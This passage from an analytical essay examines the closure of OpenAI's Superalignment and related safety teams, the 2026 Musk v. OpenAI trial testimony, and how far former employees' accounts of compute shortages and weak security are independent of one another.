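The best test of OpenAI's claim that the work would continue is what the people who stayed did next. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of them had moved to teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects. He had reason to play this down, so his account counts in OpenAI's favour. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, were still publishing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. Superalignment research therefore continued in some form, but with fewer of the people who had started it.

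### The teams that came afterwards

OpenAI never rebuilt the team under its old name. On September 25, 2024, Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Achiam. It dealt with OpenAI's mission as a whole and was not a technical research group like Leike's. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. He had left by July, according to an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

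The AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, lasted until October 2024, when Brundage resigned. Its economic research moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and Fortune reported that Brundage did not specify where the rest of the staff would go. Within about two years, OpenAI had closed three groups with a long-term safety or mission role and each time moved their members elsewhere in the company.

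Technical alignment research continued in other teams. Mikita Balesni's work on monitoring was close to what the Superalignment team was set up to do.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on Brundage's team, testified for Musk's side in Oakland on May 7, 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) gives the fullest account of her testimony. She said that her team had studied the risks of AGI, particularly the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. She also said that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there. She worried that the directors who joined after the November 2023 board crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

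Campbell said that members of the dissolved teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do. She thought it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done." Her account is the most direct sworn challenge to OpenAI's account of its reorganisations, because a member of one of its safety teams should have been able to find some safety work if the company was only moving it around.

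However, she was speaking about her own field, policy and preparedness. She wasn't on the Superalignment team, so she couldn't say from experience whether its researchers had the same difficulty. Kokotajlo's remark about people moving to similar projects suggests that at least some didn't.

The Mendocino Voice also reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve both her own team and the Superalignment team. That date is about right for her team but more than half a year too late for the Superalignment team. The reporter probably made the mistake, since it would be easy to merge the two closures into one. In Business Insider's coverage of the same testimony, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, Campbell says only that OpenAI eventually eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. Only the court transcript would show whether Campbell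 misspoke instead.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI requires massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." That answer may suit her own team, which could study concentrations of power without many chips, but it doesn't suit the Superalignment team, because Leike's whole plan was to turn compute into alignment research. He could have agreed with the lawyer that the mission needed a lot of compute, and then asked why his team couldn't get more of it.

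Campbell gave other answers that didn't help Musk. She said his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had also supported Altman's return in 2023, because she understood it to be the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She was another of the twelve former employees behind the 2025 brief, so she had taken a side before the trial, but these answers suggest she wasn't just repeating Musk's case.

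### What Altman and Kolter said

Altman testified on May 12. He said that OpenAI's founders had not wanted AGI to be "under the control of any one person," so he had been extremely uncomfortable when Musk demanded total control. According to Axios, he also argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. When Microsoft's lawyer questioned him, he said that if OpenAI decided not to commercialise some of its research for safety reasons, Microsoft couldn't either.

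Altman came closest to the dispute over the Superalignment team in his argument about money. If OpenAI needed commercial revenue to pay for safety research, the open question is how much of the resulting computing power went to that research. KTVU's *Live updates* log of his testimony records no question about the team, its closure or the 20 percent pledge. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty. Altman blamed his firing on "a breakdown of trust" with the board and said he had not been trying to deceive it.

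Kolter, who testified the same day, defended OpenAI's safety record more directly, saying, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He testified that about 200 people worked on safety, in teams including those for guardrails, preparedness, model policy and investigations. He joined the board three months after the Superalignment team closed, so his experience as a director did not cover OpenAI's treatment of that team.

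His figure is far higher than Kokotajlo's, but they were counting different people.

| Source | Date | People counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Summer 2023 | Those aligning OpenAI's current models | Probably over 100 |
| Kahn | May 2024 | The Superalignment team without its leaders | About 25 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | Those working on AGI safety | About 16, down from about 30 |
| Kolter | May 2026 | Safety staff of every kind | About 200 |

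Kolter's figure is most similar in kind to Leike's, and together they suggest that OpenAI's work on the safety of its existing models had grown. The safeguards Kolter described, such as training a model to answer correctly and monitoring its use after release, are mostly for existing models. KTVU's list of his teams doesn't include one for superintelligence, though the list may be incomplete. OpenAI could therefore have expanded its safety staff considerably and still have had fewer people working on the Superalignment team's problem than in 2023.

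### A verdict about the deadline

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on May 18 before finding that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk had accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment. He missed the legal deadline of two to three years for bringing such claims, so the jury didn't need to decide whether they were true. It made no finding on whether OpenAI had neglected safety, or on former director Tasha McCauley's allegation that Altman misled colleagues about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. OpenAI therefore can't fairly cite the verdict as an answer to Campbell, whom Musk's side called as a witness, and his loss doesn't make her testimony less credible.

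The trial was poorly suited to settling these questions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers. Even if Musk had sued in time and won, the jury could have found that OpenAI betrayed a charity without learning how much compute the Superalignment team received.

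## What each witness could know, and where they disagree

No member of the Superalignment team has given sworn testimony about its last three months from personal experience. Only Saunders and Sutskever have testified under oath. Saunders left the company in mid-February 2024, and Sutskever had apparently stopped working with the team in November 2023. Leike stayed until the end but hasn't testified publicly.

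| Witness | Last real access to the team | Position | Under oath? | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 16, 2024 | Co-leader and executive | No public testimony | Disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over core priorities |
| Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | Researcher | No | OpenAI fired him, alleging a leak; he mainly blames his security memo |
| Izmailov | Probably by late February 2024 | Researcher | No | None; OpenAI fired him, alleging a leak |
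| Saunders | February 15, 2024 | Manager of four | Yes, September 2024 | Lost faith that OpenAI would decide responsibly about AGI |
| Sutskever | About November 2023 | Co-leader, chief scientist and, until the crisis, board member | Yes, October 2025 and May 2026 | Had "a big new vision" that suited a new company |
| Schulman | Not a member; took over alignment work as the team closed | Cofounder | No public testimony | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research |
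| Fortune's six anonymous sources | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown; some may not have left |

Sutskever's date is the least certain. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving. But Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before firing him, and that Sutskever had supported the promotion with a comment like "Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him." If Sutskever wrote that after the board crisis, he was still assessing members of the team at least occasionally. He may equally have written it before the crisis, and either way, one comment on a promotion doesn't show that he was directing the research.

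A witness's seniority affects how much they could know about OpenAI's reasons for refusing the team's requests for compute. A researcher would know that a request had failed, but not necessarily why. Team members could have heard the refusals directly from Bob McGrew, but they probably learned of Mira Murati's part in them from someone else.

Some of the best-known claims are at least partly second-hand:

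- Saunders told the Senate why the team's leaders had resigned, although he had left three months before they did.
- He also testified that OpenAI's o1 model was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk. OpenAI announced o1 seven months after he left, so he must have relied on what the company published or what others told him.
- Aschenbrenner said there had been a decision not to keep the 20 percent pledge, but not that he had been present when anyone made it.

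### Did the leavers share one cause?

The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* asks why "all the safety engineers" are quitting if the concern about safety is a ruse. The campaign group answers that Leike and his peers were "sacrificing huge paydays" to tell the public the truth.

About 25 people were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI closed it, and Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had not chosen to leave. The leavers also differed in how much money they gave up. Aschenbrenner turned down almost a million dollars in equity to speak freely, while Sutskever kept a stake that was worth about $7 billion two years later. Nobody outside the company knows what Leike gave up, if anything.

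Four people in the table resigned and gave a reason. Leike and Saunders blamed the way OpenAI was run. Leike criticized the company's priorities, and Saunders told the Senate he had lost faith that OpenAI's leaders would "make responsible decisions about AGI" on their own. Sutskever and Schulman said they wanted to do different work. Kokotajlo, who was never on the team, agreed with Leike and Saunders, telling Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership."

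Aschenbrenner is harder to classify. He shared much of Leike's complaint about priorities and told Patel that he and OpenAI "had started diverging on important issues." He might eventually have resigned over those issues, but OpenAI fired him, so his departure doesn't show what he had decided about the company.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the exits weren't coordinated. They could still have had a common cause. If several people separately conclude that a company is behaving badly, that is better evidence against the company than an organised walkout, which some people join out of loyalty. But these exits weren't entirely separate. Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, and some of the researchers who left that summer may have gone mainly because both leaders had.

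The November 2023 board crisis is common to more of these departures than any single reason for leaving, but it affected people differently. Saunders stopped trusting OpenAI's governance, Sutskever lost his position, and a company lawyer later asked Aschenbrenner what he had been doing that week. It is fair to say that Leike and Saunders left over how OpenAI handled safety. Nobody has shown that Sutskever, Schulman or Izmailov did.

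### Was November 2023 the turning point?

Most of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage started getting worse with the board crisis, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Aschenbrenner, speaking under his own name, supports the majority. When Patel asked him why the team had broken down, he mentioned "personnel changes" after the board events and "some reprioritization." However, they recorded the interview at about the time Kahn's article came out, so the article may have influenced him.

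Other witnesses describe trouble that began earlier. Saunders doubted OpenAI's course at various times "during my three years" there, according to Windows Central. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and his memo to the board covered even earlier events.

One passage of the memo discussed in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* concerns Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. This dispute had little to do with neglect of safety. It was also about three years old by the time of the crisis, since Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, according to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership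 concerns*.

These witnesses disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing problems that began at different times. Sutskever's complaints about Altman's conduct go back to 2020 or earlier. Leike's complaint about safety culture covers "the past years," and Saunders's doubts date from roughly the same period. The team's shortage of compute can't have begun before July 2023, when OpenAI created the team and made the compute pledge.

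So the only direct contradiction is among Kahn's sources, who disagree about the four and a half months between the team's launch and the crisis. Saunders was on the team throughout that period and Aschenbrenner for most or all of it, but neither has said publicly whether OpenAI was refusing the team's requests then. The crisis probably made the team's position worse, but it can't explain why Leike and Saunders thought OpenAI had been putting products first for years.

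### Saunders and Sutskever on why the leaders left

Saunders wrote in his testimony that the team's "leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed." "Leaders" includes Sutskever, who gave a different explanation under oath a year later. The two statements are compatible, but a senator listening to Saunders would naturally have understood that the lack of resources drove both leaders out.

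This explanation fits Leike well. He complained about compute himself, and he moved to Anthropic, an established AI company with its own compute, to continue the same research.

Saunders's sentence fits Sutskever poorly. If Kahn's sources are right about Sutskever's absence, he could have struggled to get compute for the team only between July and November 2023. The sentence would then be true of him only if the team was already short of compute in those months, as Kahn's one dissenting source said.

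Sutskever thought that compute mattered. When the judge at the trial asked how more computing had helped OpenAI, Sutskever compared the change to "the difference between an ant and a cat," according to AI News. A shortage would have bothered him. But someone who mainly wanted more compute would be unlikely to leave OpenAI for a new company that hadn't raised any money yet, unless he preferred controlling all of a smaller supply to asking for part of a larger one.

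Sutskever is the better witness to his own motives, though not an ideal one. He testified that he had discussed the deposition only with his lawyers and hadn't talked to Altman for ten months to a year, so he probably hadn't coordinated his answer with OpenAI. But he thought OpenAI was probably paying those lawyers. His memory was also hazy; when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had resigned in May 2024, he said he didn't remember but that "it sounds within the range."

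Saunders's sentence is best read as describing Leike and perhaps some of the researchers. Even then, "resigned" doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner and Izmailov.

### Ten voices, perhaps eight people

By the end of September 2024, one could count ten sources saying that the team lacked resources. Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders spoke under their own names, and Kahn had six anonymous sources. The tenth was a person on the team who told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute, as quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*.

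These ten sources may be as few as eight people, because some may have been counted twice. TechCrunch's source could easily be one of Kahn's six, since the reports came out within days of each other. Kahn's sources may also include someone who later spoke by name. Aschenbrenner is unlikely, because Kahn wrote that his sources feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, and by then Aschenbrenner had neither. Leike is also unlikely, because Kahn wrote that five sources backed up Leike's account and the sixth disagreed about the timing. Saunders can't be ruled out in the same way, although there is no evidence that he spoke to Kahn.

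It matters more how these people knew. If McGrew told the team about each refusal, several of them may be reporting the same few messages. A simple formula shows how much difference this makes:

new odds = old odds × rⁿ

Here n is the number of independent reports, and r is how many times more likely a witness is to report a shortage if there was one than if there wasn't. If r is 3, six independent reports would multiply the odds of a shortage by 729, but six people repeating one report would multiply them only by 3. Kahn's sources probably fall somewhere in between, because some of them may have had their own requests refused.

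Witnesses can also pick up each other's language. Fortune quoted Leike's line about "shiny products" on the day he posted it. In July, Saunders accused OpenAI of "prioritizing getting out newer, shinier products," as quoted in Futurism's *Safety Theater*, and Windows Central noticed the resemblance at the time. Saunders may have picked up the phrase from Leike's thread, or both men may have used it at work, where Leike had been his manager. Either way, the shared wording shows that they agreed, which Saunders later confirmed to the Senate, but it doesn't add a new event. Saunders's account of arguing over the draft Preparedness Framework does add one, because Leike's thread doesn't mention that argument.

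The accounts of Altman's honesty have the same problem. Helen Toner testified that the board's decision to fire Altman began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns to her (Click2Houston, 2026). Much of Sutskever's memo came from Murati, so Toner's testimony adds little independent support for those parts. But Toner also complained that Altman resisted the board's oversight, and as a director she could see that for herself.

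Collections of published criticism can make the evidence look larger than it is. In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released a long collection called "The OpenAI Files". Nolan notes that news outlets had already published much of it. It is convenient for reference, but a claim that appears both there and in the original article still has only one source.

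### When a second account really helps

A second account counts as independent support only if the witness learned about the problem some other way. The best sign of this is a detail that the earlier witness never gave. Aschenbrenner's and Saunders's accounts of OpenAI's weak security partly meet this standard.

Aschenbrenner and Saunders gave the same general judgement of OpenAI's security in nearly identical words. Aschenbrenner told Patel that when OpenAI had to make trade-offs, "security was not prioritized." Three months later, Saunders told the Senate that the company's "internal security was not prioritized." Saunders knew Aschenbrenner's story by then, as he and Kokotajlo had repeated part of it in their August letter to California's leaders. Saunders may have reached the same opinion by himself, but the similar wording means we can't assume he did.

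Saunders said that for long periods he could have bypassed the access controls and stolen GPT-4. Aschenbrenner said nothing like this in the interview, so Saunders can't have taken the claim from there. Saunders also joined OpenAI about two years before Aschenbrenner and could have seen lapses that were over by the time Aschenbrenner arrived. His claim adds support for the broad conclusion that OpenAI's security was poor.

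Saunders's account doesn't confirm the rest of Aschenbrenner's story, because Saunders didn't describe first-hand the major incident in 2023 or the warning Aschenbrenner says he received. The two men were also on the same team, and Aschenbrenner had shown his security memo to a few colleagues. If Saunders was one of them, he may have first learned of some weaknesses from the memo.

OpenAI's admission that a hacker got into its internal forum is more independent evidence, since the company had no wish to help Saunders or Aschenbrenner. But the hacker never reached the models, so the breach doesn't confirm that employees could have stolen GPT-4. The most useful witness on that point would be someone from OpenAI's security staff who remembers the same access-control flaws and had never discussed them with either man.
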